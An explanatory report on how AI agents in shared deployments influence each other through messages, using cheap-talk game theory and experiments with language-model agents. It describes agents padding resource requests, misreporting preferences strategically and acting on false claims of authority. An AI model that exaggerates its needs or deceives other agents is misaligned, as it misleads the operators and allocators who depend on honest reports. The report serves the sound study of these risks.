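# Strategic communication and steering among AI agents that share tasks and resources

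## How a message from one AI agent reaches another agent's decision

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task by reading text, writing text and operating software tools. Companies increasingly run many agents at once, often on the same codebase, market or queue of jobs. A *shared deployment* is any such setting, whether or not the agents have the same owner or goal. An agent's messages there become part of what other agents read before they act, so it can change what they do without touching their permissions or code. The study of strategic communication is about when a reader should believe such messages, given that the writer may gain by lying.

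A research group's agents might share 100 hours of processor time a day, with one agent, the allocator, dividing the hours. The allocator cannot look inside the other agents' jobs, so it relies on their written estimates of how many hours they need. If an agent's instructions reward it only for finishing its own job, it has some reason to ask for 45 hours when 20 would do, and the allocator has some reason to discount the estimate.

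The example is invented, but researchers have built similar systems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with finite bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded the system with programs that polled it 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each request took almost no effort to send, and the volume of requests didn't show which jobs mattered.

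### From text to action

One agent, the *sender*, first writes a message, which in some systems has a fixed form. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, recommends a template in which each message names its sender and receiver and carries a type, such as "inform", "request" or "propose". The template includes no check that an "inform" message is true. A short piece of code then turns the message into a few lines of prompt for the receiving agent.

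The text can travel through several channels. A direct message goes to a named agent, while a post on a shared board is available to whoever reads the board next. A commit note is the line or two that a programmer or an agent attaches to a change in a codebase for later workers to read. Agents also leave text in shared files and in memory entries, which are notes that an agent keeps for later sessions and that other agents may load too. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming product, agents in a team share a task list, claim work from it and write to each other directly, and separate sessions can exchange messages without forming a team. Agents also improvise channels. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that had been fighting over a codebase used commit notes and text files to apologise and arrange a truce. Any shared place where agents leave text for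 one another can serve as a *message board*, even if nobody built it for that purpose.

Whatever the channel, a message ends up in the context window of the *receiver*, the agent that reads the message and then acts. The context window is the text that a language model takes in before it produces its next output, and it also holds the receiver's instructions, notes and tool results. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an agent's history as the sequence of its observations, the messages it has received and its own past actions, and its policy as a function from that history to probabilities over what it does next.

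Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, reduce peer influence to the case of two agents. The receiver's output is *f*(*C*, *O*), where *C* is the context it already has about the task and *O* is what its peer wrote. The peer's influence is the difference *O* makes to that output. To measure it, they had a model classify a text, showed it the opposite answer from a peer with the peer's explanation, and asked again. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible shift), influence exceeded 0.5 in most cases. The peers had nothing to gain by misleading the receiver, so the tests show much less about how a receiver handles a self-interested sender than about how far messages move it.

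Then the receiver acts; in the example, the allocator sets the day's shares. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide this step into three parts: delivering a message, having the authority to approve an action, and having the power to carry it out. With a $100 expense claim, one agent may forward an approval that it has no right to sign, and payment still depends on another agent requesting it and on the payment tool accepting the proof of approval. When the researchers supplied invalid proofs, two models, Nemotron and Llama, still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, respectively. A fixed software check at the tool blocked all of those requests, so a message can persuade the receiver without changing the outcome.

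Finally, other agents see the action and respond to it. Once the allocator has granted 45 hours to one agent, the agents that made modest requests have fewer hours left to share, and they take this into account when they write the next day's requests. *PCM* (2026), which proposes a protocol for verifiable messages, explains that the effect compounds in a chain of agents because a false claim that one agent accepts becomes a premise for every agent downstream.

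### When a request reads as an instruction

A human manager would know that a note reading "give my project 45 hours" is a colleague's request, but a language model has to work out from the surrounding text whether it is a request or an order from someone entitled to give one. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction as the smallest unit of natural-language command that influences a model's behaviour, and an instruction's privilege as its level of authority, which derives from how far the system or its designer trusts the source. The wording of a command doesn't establish its privilege, so the system has to supply that by other means.

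Developers mostly give a message authority by assigning it a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published account of how its models should behave, ranks the company's own rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's. Tool results, assistant messages and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. But OpenAI also describes the user role as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Whoever connects the agents therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, how much weight one agent's words have with another. For example, one agent may ask another that allocates hours to "give my project 45 hours". This request has no authority if the allocating agent fetches it with a tool, but it has the authority of a user's instruction if the developer's code pastes it, unquoted, into a user message. Standards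 for communication between agents can have the same ambiguity. In an early version of Google's Agent2Agent protocol, every message has the role of either "user" or "agent", and the agent that asks for work takes the role of user.

Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company intends its models to behave, how Claude should treat a message from another agent depends on that agent's role in the conversation. An orchestrator, which assigns work to subagents, acts as their operator or user, so they should give its instructions weight. The orchestrator should treat whatever the subagents send back only as input, and any instructions in it as information. Claude also does not have to obey an agent that represents the other side in a negotiation. By this standard, the allocator should read "give my project 45 hours" as evidence that an agent is asking for 45 hours, and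 then judge the request.

Both documents state aims that models do not yet fully meet. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the spec. Anthropic notes that most applications test agents only on fulfilling users' requests, which gives them little exposure to senders who mean to exploit them. Signs of authority can also make agents more likely to act on false claims. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues attached authenticated, delegated authority to a claim, and Claude became 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose the protected action when the claim was false. The increase was similar when the claim was true. Claude could not tell the two cases apart, so the credential increased its reliance on the claim without improving its accuracy. A further test with other tasks and three models found no consistent rise, and a verified identity made Nemotron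 less likely to act.

### Payoffs, equilibria and kinds of message

Most of the terms for describing the effects of such a message come from game theory. A *game* is a situation in which each player's result depends on what the others do. A *payoff* is a number for how good a result is for a given player. Assigning payoffs to a language-model agent requires an assumption about its goals, because an experimenter can write "maximise your own hours" into a prompt but cannot be sure that the model pursues that goal and nothing else. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

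*Cheap talk* is a message that has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody, and cannot be verified. "This job needs 45 hours" is cheap talk if the allocator cannot check it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which maps game theory onto machine learning, sets out the order of play: each agent privately observes its type (here, what its job really needs), all agents send messages at once, and then all act. The messages can affect payoffs only by changing what an agent does.

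A *costly signal* is a message or act that is credible because faking it would cost the sender too much. Payment is one source of this cost. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao and Zhang, 2026), language-model agents bid for shares of a fixed capacity *C*. When all bids add up to *X*, an agent that bids *x* receives the share *x*/*X* of the capacity at a price of *X*/*C* per unit, so it pays *x* in total. An agent with a 20-hour job could still bid for 45 hours, but it would pay for 25 hours it doesn't need.

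A *commitment* fixes in advance what an agent will do or report, so that it cannot later choose otherwise. The allocator might bind itself to audit one job in ten, or an agent might hand its reporting over to a program that copies the figures from the job's log.

*Steering* here means changing what another agent does by choosing what it reads or sees, without changing its payoffs, permissions or weights (the numbers inside the model that training has fixed). Researchers who study the insides of models also use the word for activation steering, in which an engineer pushes a model's output in some direction by adding a chosen pattern of numbers to its internal activations while it runs. This requires access to the model itself, whereas an agent can steer by message with only a place to write.

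### What messages can do when interests agree, differ or clash

Suppose two agents can each report their true need or pad it. Padding gets an agent more hours whatever the other one does, but when both pad, the allocator can no longer tell urgent jobs from trivial ones, and both agents are worse off than if both had been honest. This is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, with honest reporting as cooperation and padding as defection. In a single round, a promise to report honestly should change nothing, since the agent that made it still gains by breaking it.

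Suppose the two agents could pool their hours for one long run that neither has enough hours to do alone, and that a lone contributor wastes its share. This is a *Stag Hunt*, a game in which cooperating is the best choice if the others cooperate too but leaves an agent worse off if they do not. The message "I will contribute" can be informative here even without proof, because a sender that plans to contribute needs the other agent to believe it, and in this version a sender gains nothing by lying to get the other to contribute.

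How much a message can influence a decision depends on how closely the agents' interests agree. If the allocator and the other agents are all scored by how many urgent jobs the group finishes, they all benefit from honest figures, and a claim can be informative even if sending it doesn't itself affect anyone's score. Such claims, known as cheap talk, may still be uninformative. If the allocator ignores every claim, no agent gains by wording its claim carefully, and if the claims are noise, the allocator is right to ignore them. Theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) restates the standard result that cheap talk allows such outcomes but can inform when interests are sufficiently aligned.

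When two agents split a fixed quota of hours, their interests are completely opposed, so a claim that helps its sender hurts its reader. In theory, the agents should then only babble, sending messages that carry no information. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which human senders revealed more than equilibrium predicts, even in one-shot encounters, and treats it as an open question whether language models do the same.

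In most shared deployments, the interests of the allocator and an agent probably overlap only in part. Both want the agent's job to finish, but the agent wants a safety margin of resources that the allocator would rather give to another agent. Messages can then convey some of the truth, and how much depends on the sender's *bias*, the distance between the action the sender wants and the one that is best for the receiver.

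An agent can also gain by understating its needs. *Quota Marketplace* (2026), a paper on sharing hardware for machine-learning training, gives an example in which two agents share two units of hardware in each of two rounds. Agent 1 values each first-round unit at ε, which is less than one half, and both agents value each second-round unit at 1. Suppose the rule gives priority to whoever has used less so far. If agent 1 takes both units in the first round, agent 2 takes both in the second, and agent 1 ends up with 2ε, which is less than 1. Agent 1 therefore reports that it needs nothing in the first round. The agents then split the second-round units, so agent 1 gets 1, but two units it could have used sit idle. Under another rule, agent 1 would report honestly, but agent 2 would gain by requesting first-round units it has no use for.

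Language-model agents find chances to gain by lying at least some of the time. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents reported their preferences, which different rules used to match them with partners. They mostly told the truth under two rules that gave them nothing to gain by lying. Under the Boston mechanism, where some lies help, an exploratory analysis suggested that they misreported strategically when they could see everyone's preferences and the quotas. Under EADA, another rule that can be manipulated, their misreports often left them worse off.

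### How agents differ from the players in the theory

Agents in a shared deployment are often copies of one model, and copies tend to do the same thing. Textbook game theory instead assumes that players choose independently, and many of its reasons for trusting them depend on the players expecting to meet again. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a project to build a game, 18 of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, named "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. If five agents report a shortage, the allocator may therefore have only one independent report. Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on Claude, but still less than people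 do.

Training is another reason language models differ from the receiver in a cheap-talk model, who considers what the sender stands to gain from a claim before giving it any weight. Developers train language models to be helpful and to follow instructions in the text they are given, which may not teach them to consider a sender's motives. Anthropic concluded that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but is not disposed to act on that knowledge without prompting.

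People who make false claims also tend to face consequences later, because others remember who made them. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* lists reputation, reliable histories and repeated interaction among the things that can make messages credible even when sending them carries no direct penalty. Many agents have none of these. An operator can copy or repurpose an agent, and its next session may start with no memory of the last. An agent that exaggerates its claim in one session may not be, in any useful sense, the same agent that applies in the next. Even if it is, an allocator that also starts without memory can't hold it to account.

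## When a costless, unbacked message can be believed

An allocator that has no record of an agent and cannot check its figures still knows roughly what the agent wants. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that such a sender, if biased, can convey some of the truth to a receiver, but only in broad categories, which become broader as the bias grows.

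### One sender, one receiver and a known bias

The sender knows the state, a number *t*. In the quota example, *t* is the share of the day's 100 hours that the agent's job needs. The allocator knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The agent sends a costless message, and the allocator then chooses *a*, the share it grants.

The allocator's payoff is −(*a* − *t*)². It does best by granting exactly what the job needs, and missing by 20 hours lowers its payoff four times as much as missing by 10. The agent's payoff is −(*a* − *t* − *b*)², so it wants a grant of *t* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Both sides know *b*. If *b* = 0.1, the agent wants a safety margin of 10 hours.

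This is the simplest version of the model. Sobel's (2007) survey, *Signaling Games*, states the general theorem, which covers many other payoffs and distributions, provided that both sides want a higher action when the state is higher and that the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

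Suppose the allocator took every figure at face value. An agent that needs 20 hours would ask for 30, so full honesty is not an equilibrium. If the allocator learned to subtract 10 hours, the agent would ask for 40. Farrell and Rabin (1996) make the general point in their review article *Cheap Talk* that the sender can add back any discount the receiver applies. They argue that the allocator still need not ignore the agent altogether, because a message can be meaningful without being precise. If the allocator only ever responds in a few ways, the next larger grant may be more than the agent wants, even with its bias.

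### Why only "low need" and "high need" survive

Let the agent say either "low need" or "high need", with the line between them at some value *c*. On hearing "low need", the allocator's best guess is the middle of the low range, *c*/2. On hearing "high need", it is (1 + *c*)/2. An agent whose need is exactly *c* has to be indifferent between the two grants, since otherwise agents just to one side of the line would switch messages. That agent wants *c* + *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between the grants:

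*c* + *b* = (1 + 2*c*)/4, so *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the line between "low need" and "high need" falls at 0.3, or 30 hours. The allocator grants 15 hours to an agent that says "low need" and 65 hours to one that says "high need". An agent that needs exactly 30 hours wants 40, and each grant differs from that by 25 hours. An agent that needs 20 hours wants 30, so it prefers the 15-hour grant to the 65-hour one and truthfully says "low need".

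The same reasoning limits how many ranges there can be. With *N* ranges, indifference at each boundary makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the shortest has length *d*, the lengths add up to *Nd* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *d* must be positive, *N* ranges are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. For *b* = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two ranges and 1.2 with three, so at most two ranges are possible.

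The ranges are narrower at the bottom because the agent is biased upwards. "Low need" narrows the agent's need to a 30-hour range, while "high need" narrows it only to a 70-hour range. An allocator that knows an agent tends to pad its requests should therefore learn more from a small request than from a large one.

When the allocator knows only that the need lies in a range of length *L*, its expected loss is *L*²/12. The average over the two ranges is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, with no information. In hours, the allocator's typical error (the square root of the expected loss) falls from 29 to 18. The table applies the same formulas to other biases, using the largest number of ranges each one allows.

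| Bias *b* | Most ranges possible | Lengths of the ranges | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.02 up to 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

At *b* = 1/4 the dividing line reaches zero, so the "low need" range disappears. The only equilibrium left is babbling, in which the allocator grants 50 hours whatever the agent writes.

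The agent loses from this too. Its expected loss is always the allocator's loss plus *b*², or 0.093 under babbling and 0.041 with two categories. If the allocator could rely on honest figures, the agent would get exactly what its job needs, 10 hours less than it wants, and its loss would be only 0.01. Exaggerating doesn't raise the average grant, which is 50 hours in all three cases, because the allocator allows for it. Before it learns what its job needs, the agent would choose to give up the ability to lie. Cheap talk gives it no way to do so, which is why commitments and costly signals matter.

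### Agents that always want more

The two-category result holds only if an agent that needs 20 hours prefers 15 hours to 65. It may prefer 15 if idle hours count against it or if its operator pays for them. An agent rewarded only for finishing its own job would take the 65.

Sobel's survey shows that if every sender prefers the same action whatever its private information, all of them will send whichever message brings that action about, and the receiver learns nothing. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would be miserable in a job that doesn't suit her, she can tell the employer the truth. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, the employer learns nothing from her saying "my ability is high". Similarly, if an operator writes "get as many hours as you can" into an agent's prompt, the allocator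 can't learn from the agent's requests how many hours it needs, however they are worded.

Even so, such an agent may be able to tell the allocator something about its priorities. According to Sobel's survey, Chakraborty and Harbaugh found conditions under which a sender can credibly rank several quantities even when it cannot credibly report any of them. An agent with two jobs might exaggerate the urgency of both and still have no reason to lie about which is more urgent. An allocator could therefore ask agents to rank their jobs instead of reporting totals.

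A second informed sender can also help. Suppose two agents know what a job needs and report at the same time. If their reports differ, the allocator can choose a grant that neither agent likes, and this can keep both honest when their biases are small enough. But equilibrium only means that neither agent can gain by changing its report alone. Two copies of the same model might pad their reports by the same amount, and the matching reports would give the allocator no sign of it.

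*Noisy talk*, a theoretical paper on communication with errors, proves that adding a sufficiently small amount of noise to a channel can raise welfare for almost every level of bias, given quadratic payoffs and a uniformly distributed state. The result depends on carefully chosen noise in a simple model, so it does not justify leaving a faulty message queue unrepaired.

### Babbling when both sides speak English

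Theory allows more than one outcome for *b* = 0.1, because the two-category arrangement and babbling are both equilibria. Babbling is always an equilibrium, even when sender and receiver want exactly the same thing.

Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium "absurd" in cases where nobody has a reason to lie. People who share a language start from what the words usually mean, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, listeners may disbelieve a message, but they will understand it. Language models learned their vocabulary from human text, so the same argument should apply to them. When communication between such agents fails, a conflict of interest, or a receiver that handles one badly, is a more likely cause than misunderstanding.

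Another argument favours the more informative outcome. Sobel's survey describes a condition that Chen, Kartik and Sobel used to choose among equilibria. Under this condition, the sender with the lowest possible state must not wish that the receiver knew it. Suppose an agent's job needs no hours, but the agent wants 10. Babbling fails the condition because it gives the agent 50 hours, 40 more than it wants, so the agent would rather the allocator knew the truth and granted it nothing, which is only 10 fewer than it wants. The two-category equilibrium meets the condition because the agent gets 15 hours by saying "low need", and that is closer to 10 than nothing would be.

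An agent that needs 70 hours wants 80, but saying "high need" gets it only 65. It might instead say, "I need at least 63 hours, and no agent that needs less would gain by telling you so." If the allocator believed this, it would grant about 82 hours. The claim would be true, because the agents that prefer 82 hours to 65 are exactly those that need more than about 63. But once those agents had their own message, "high need" would cover only needs between 30 and 63 hours, the allocator would cut that grant to about 47, and the line between "low" and "high" would move too. Joseph Farrell proposed rejecting any equilibrium that such a new message could upset. Sobel agrees with Rabin that this rejects too much, because no equilibrium passes in the leading examples. So even in the simplest model, theorists have not settled which plain-English claims a rational receiver should accept.

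### Announcing what one is about to do

Agents also write about their plans, such as "I will contribute my hours to the joint run." Unlike a fact about a job, a plan is something the sender can still change, and the receiver's reaction may affect whether the sender does so.

Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties that make an announced plan believable. A message is *self-committing* if the sender wants to carry it out once the receiver believes it. It is *self-signalling* if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true. When two friends want to eat together and three restaurants are equally good, "I'm off to Eatery 2" has both properties. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, "I will cooperate" has neither, because the sender does better by defecting even if the other player believes the message, and wants to be believed whether or not the message is true.

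The Stag Hunt falls in between. The payoffs below are from the version in Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In this example, the players are two agents, and each agent chooses whether to pool its hours with the other's for one long run or keep them for small jobs. Each cell lists the row agent's payoff first.

| | Other agent contributes | Other agent keeps its hours |
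|---|---|---|
| Contributes | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Keeps its hours | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If an agent thinks the other will contribute with probability *p*, contributing is worth 9*p* on average. Keeping its hours is worth 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. Contributing is therefore better only if *p* is above 7/8. Both agents prefer joint contribution, but each needs to be very confident that the other will contribute.

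"I will contribute" is self-committing here, since an agent that expects the other to contribute gets 9 by contributing and 8 by keeping its hours. But an agent that plans to keep its hours also gains if the other contributes, getting 8 instead of 7, perhaps because the queue for small jobs is then shorter, so it would make the same announcement. This problem did not arise in the milder Stag Hunt of the previous section, where an agent that kept its hours gained nothing from the other's contribution. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate in his game "conveys no information about what the players will do". A receiver that initially put the probability of the other contributing below 7/8 should therefore leave its estimate unchanged and keep its hours.

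Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but doubt the prediction. They suspect that talk "will do a good deal" to bring the players to the better outcome, though they offer no proof. Farrell had earlier suggested that much depends on when the sender decides what to do. If it has already decided to keep its hours, Aumann's criticism is compelling. If it speaks before deciding, a sender that expects to be believed will want to contribute, which makes its announcement true. The temptation to deceive is also small, since a defector gains only one point by being believed. Even a modest dislike of lying would make the message self-signalling if it outweighed that point.

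Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona. In each pair, one student marked an intended move on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose. In the version that used Aumann's payoffs, multiplied by ten, 89 of 90 senders announced cooperation, and both players cooperated in 77 of those 89 pairs. Without messages, both cooperated in only 17% of pairs. Promise-keeping alone doesn't explain the difference, because in a Prisoner's Dilemma 71 of 90 senders promised to cooperate and only 7 of those 71 did.

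Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing, using a Stag Hunt with slightly different payoffs. When senders announced before choosing, both players cooperated in 88% of pairs. When senders had to record their choice before writing the message, the figure fell to 38%. The groups varied widely, with two of the six settling on near-total cooperation and two on near-total defection. The payoffs were the same in both conditions, but the wording on the slips changed from "I intend to play" to "I indicate that my play is". Charness sees no obvious theoretical reason why the order should matter.

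Other evidence favours Aumann. In *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton let both players send messages in a game that also requires a belief of 7/8. According to Charness, when both announced cooperation in their experiment, players followed through only half the time. In a similar game where a defector had no stake in what the other did, the rate was 96%, so the incentive that worried Aumann does seem to matter. Yet when Charness used Clark, Kay and Sefton's payoffs with one-way written messages, both players cooperated in 84% of pairs. He offers several possible reasons for the difference, including the one-way messages, the use of paper instead of computers and a different group of students, but does not choose among them. People's announcements are therefore often informative even when a liar could make the same ones, but how informative depends on details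 the theory leaves out.

Human senders generally reveal more than these models predict. Farrell and Rabin write that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests, and they cite bargaining experiments in which people who could talk achieved larger gains from trade than the theoretical maximum for self-interested bargainers. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* lists four later studies, published between 2006 and 2022, in which senders overcommunicated. Results for receivers are more mixed, since some give biased messages too much weight and others discount them too heavily. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* still found, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts, that messages became less informative as the two sides' preferences diverged. People may be more honest than predicted because they find lying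 unpleasant in itself, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies senders whose payoff falls when they lie. A language model may or may not have acquired a similar reluctance in training, so the human results are a poor substitute for testing language models directly.

### What repetition and longer talk add

An agent that deals with the same allocator every day has more to lose from a lie. Suppose the allocator learns each evening, from the job's log, what the agent actually needed, and ignores the agent for good after one false figure. With *b* = 0.1, lying raises the agent's payoff by at most 0.01 that day. It then lowers the agent's payoff by about 0.083 on every later day, the difference between honest reporting and babbling. If each day is followed by another with probability δ, the agent can expect δ/(1 − δ) further days, so honesty is the better choice as long as δ is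 at least about 11%. Even at *b* = 0.25, where a single meeting allows only babbling, 43% is enough. The allocator's threat to ignore the agent is believable because babbling is an equilibrium.

A known last day weakens this arrangement. At *b* = 0.25 or above, only babbling is possible on the last day, so the agent has no reason to protect its reputation on the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. At *b* = 0.1 the effect is smaller, because the allocator can still reward past honesty on the last day by listening to "low need" and "high need". *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that in games with a fixed end, a small amount of uncertainty about players' payoffs can make a reputation worth building. If the allocator thinks an agent might be honest by disposition, a self-interested agent therefore has a reason to imitate an honest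 one, even at *b* = 0.25 or above.

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) applies this idea to advice from someone whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information, and may eventually benefit from exploiting that credibility. Suppose an allocator thinks an agent is equally likely to be honest or self-interested, and that a self-interested agent would lie in half of its reports. One accurate report raises the probability that the agent is honest from 50% to 67%, and a second raises it to 80%. But if a self-interested agent would never lie about small jobs, the allocator learns nothing about an agent's motives from a perfect record on small jobs. The allocator would be wrong to rely on that record when the agent asks for half the cluster.

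Longer conversations can help even within a single encounter. The standard reference on extended cheap talk is Aumann and Hart (2003), and Sobel reports in his survey that extra rounds enlarge the set of possible equilibrium outcomes. One reason is that two parties can create a lottery that neither controls. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, each player says "odd" or "even" at the same moment, and they follow one plan if the words match and another if they don't. An agent that cannot be sure what grant will follow its claim may have less to gain by distorting it. Farrell and Rabin also cite Rabin's 1994 result that, with enough rounds of talk about plans, each player in every plausible equilibrium expects at least what it would get in the other's favourite outcome. None of this guarantees a good result, and the lottery fails if one agent can read the other's word before posting its own,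 as it could on an ordinary message board, or if two copies of one model reliably pick the same word.

### Agents that are copied, reset or renamed

The calculation for repeated dealings assumes that the agent cares about later days, but many agents have no reason to. If an operator starts a fresh instance each morning and rewards it only for that day's job, δ is zero for that instance, and even a complete record gives it no motive to be honest. An agent with a memory file of yesterday's messages can learn that it has a reputation, but its instructions must still give it a reason to protect that reputation.

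The allocator also has to link a past lie to the agent that told it. Let *r* be the probability that it both discovers a false figure and later ties it to the right agent. With *b* = 0.1, honesty then requires *r* × δ/(1 − δ) to be at least 0.12. For an agent that expects nine more days, an *r* of between 1% and 2% is enough, so even a patchy log could deter lying. If the agent can return under a new name at no cost, *r* falls to zero. The allocator then has to treat every unfamiliar name as a possible liar with a new account, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

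A reputation can belong to a name that several individuals use. According to *Kreps (1990)* (2016), an academic wiki's summary, David Kreps's work on corporate culture separates the identity that carries a reputation from the entity that acts under it. A firm's name can stay trustworthy while its staff come and go, and an operator could likewise give a succession of agents one lasting name. For this to work, whoever acts under the name must share in its future value, as a firm's owner does, but an instance that will soon end has no such share.

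Copies running at the same time also complicate this. If fifty copies share a name and one pads its request, that copy keeps the extra hours for its own job, while the allocator trusts all fifty less. If each copy has its own name, only the one that padded loses trust, but the allocator then has fifty short records instead of one long one. It could pool them because the copies share the same weights. The pooled record would be some evidence of the model's general honesty, but much weaker evidence of *b*, which a single line in an agent's prompt can change.

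## What happens when agents announce their intentions before acting

Human players often do what they announce, even when a liar could have announced the same thing, as the students in Charness's study did. To test whether language models do the same, researchers have agents play a game with fixed payoffs and compare those that can send a message before each move with those that can't.

### Small models stop alternating

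The largest of these experiments is *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, by Nunzio Lorè, Hongan Zhu and Babak Heydari. They ran 19,200 pairs of agents for ten rounds each on four small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2). In half the pairs, each agent wrote one sentence to its partner before every round, and neither saw the other's sentence until both had written. The agents did not know how many rounds they would play.

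Each pair played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift or Harmony. In Snowdrift, a player does better by defecting if the other cooperates and by cooperating if the other defects. In Harmony, cooperating is better whatever the other does. The payoffs were always 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, in a different order for each game. The prompts left out the games' names and presented each game in six ways, for example as a business decision or as a matter between friends or countries. Four models, four games and six framings give 96 comparisons between pairs with messages and pairs without.

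The outcome was *switching*, the share of rounds after the first in which an agent changed its action from the round before. An agent that always cooperates or always defects scores 0%. Agents switched 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 comparisons, increased it in five and had no clear effect in the other 20.

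Without messages, Qwen changed its action in every round in 91.5% of its runs, and Granite did so in 83.2%. An agent that chose each move independently at random would switch at most half the time on average. In Harmony, both agents alternated perfectly in 591 of Qwen's 600 pairs, and about three quarters of those pairs moved in step, cooperating together in one round and defecting together in the next. Moving in step earns each agent an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 5 for steady cooperation. Retaliation can't explain this pattern, since two agents that copied each other's last move would never alternate in step. Lorè and colleagues say the pattern would fit a tendency to avoid repeating the most recent output, but they did not test this by varying how the prompt presented earlier rounds.

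Much of the main result therefore comes from Qwen and Granite, which stopped alternating once they had messages to read. Switching fell by 83.2 percentage points for Qwen and 73.5 for Granite, but by only 14.5 for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon. All five reversals came from Gemma and Falcon, in the social and team framings.

Besides making play steadier, messages raised the average payoff by 0.4 to 1.0 points per agent per round and the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. Measuring only how often agents switched would have missed these gains, because two agents that always defect switch as little as two that always cooperate.

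### What the models were responding to

Lorè and colleagues then replayed 38,400 decisions from the games with messages. They kept the history of each game fixed, changed only the current message and recorded the probability that the model would cooperate. If that probability is *p* in one round and *q* in the next, the chance that the two actions differ is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = (*q* − *p*)² + [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)].

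The squared term is *drift*, how much the model's inclination changes between rounds. The bracket is *action uncertainty*, how undecided the model is within each round. A model that goes from a 90% chance of cooperating to a 10% chance has an 82% chance of switching, of which 64 percentage points come from drift. A model that stays at 50% has a 50% chance of switching, all of it from uncertainty.

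For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. Reduced uncertainty accounted for 8.7 of those points and reduced drift for 4.2. Unrelated text in the same place lowered it by 7.4 points, so more than half of the immediate effect did not require a message about the game. But labelling the unrelated text as the partner's message raised expected switching by 8.2 points. Qwen's own message lowered it by 13.1 points when labelled as the partner's, about as much as the partner's real message did, while the partner's message labelled as Qwen's own lowered it by only 4.4. Qwen seems to respond to relevant text labelled as its partner's, whoever wrote it.

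The other models did not show this pattern. Falcon responded about equally to real messages and unrelated text. The latest message had almost no immediate effect on Gemma or Granite. Granite's 73.5-point fall therefore probably depends on something that builds up during a game, such as earlier messages or the agent's own announcements.

Agents also interpreted messages differently depending on what their partner had just done. In a further test, each model received either a message about mutual benefit or a self-interested one. With Gemma, the self-interested message raised expected switching by 11.9 points compared with the mutual-benefit message if the partner had just cooperated, and lowered it by 24.3 points if the partner had just defected. All four models showed some interaction of this kind, though it was weakest in Qwen.

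Finally, the researchers altered the models' internal activations during the Prisoner's Dilemma. They found a pattern that distinguished the two kinds of message and removed it whenever the agent chose an action. Removing it at one late layer of Qwen raised switching from 6% to 70%. They did not test whether removing a random pattern would do the same, so the result shows that play depends on this pattern but not that the messages affect play only through it.

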